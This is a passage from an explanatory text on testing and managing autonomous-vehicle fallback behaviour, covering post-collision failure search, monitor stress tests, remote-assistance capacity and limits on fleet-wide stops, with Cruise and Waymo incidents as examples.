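Many searches for failures could not have found the Cruise pull-over because they end each simulated run at the first collision. Testing a fallback requires continuing the run until the car has stopped for good. It also requires a definition of failure that covers events after the collision, such as "the car moves while someone is touching it or lying beneath it", and a simulator that can represent a person under a car.

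Searching for failures matters because a fallback may fail only when several things go wrong together. Suppose the software misjudges the location of one impact in 50, and the map mislabels the lane edge in one place in 100. If the errors are independent, they coincide in one collision in 5,000. A team would need about 15,000 random simulated collisions for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once. A search that controls where the person falls, what the sensors detect and which map labels are wrong could find it much sooner.

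Developers can also use differential stress testing to look for harm a mechanism adds, by comparing the car with its monitor on and off instead of two software versions. The scene should include a motorcycle or a car close behind, with realistic reaction times, because needless braking will look harmless if the simulated drivers behind react instantly.

Remote assistance needs its own test, in which hundreds of simulated cars share one support team. The developer can vary the size of the blackout, the number of staff on duty and the network delay, and measure how many cars are stopped and where. Waymo's backlog came from the number of requests, so this test could have exposed it without detailed camera images or an accurate model of tyre grip.

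### Limiting how many cars stop at once

A company can limit how many cars are in a place where they might all have to stop. In the blackout example, keeping 150 cars in the area instead of 300 would have about the same effect as halving the requests, with around eight cars stopped at any moment instead of 100. The company can't simply cap emergency stops, because a car that has lost its brakes or its vision can't delay stopping.

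This works best for events that the company can expect, such as fireworks or a storm, but even then it may not be enough. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo's reduced fleet still caused traffic jams on flooded streets in the November 2026 storm. Each car protects its passengers by stopping short of deep water, but several stopped cars can block traffic.

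When there is no warning, the company has to manage the cars already on the road. It can stop sending new ones into the area, assign each car its own parking place so they don't end up at the same kerb, and answer requests from cars blocking a junction or a fire station before requests from cars at the roadside. Telling every car to pull over immediately could recreate the jam on the side streets.
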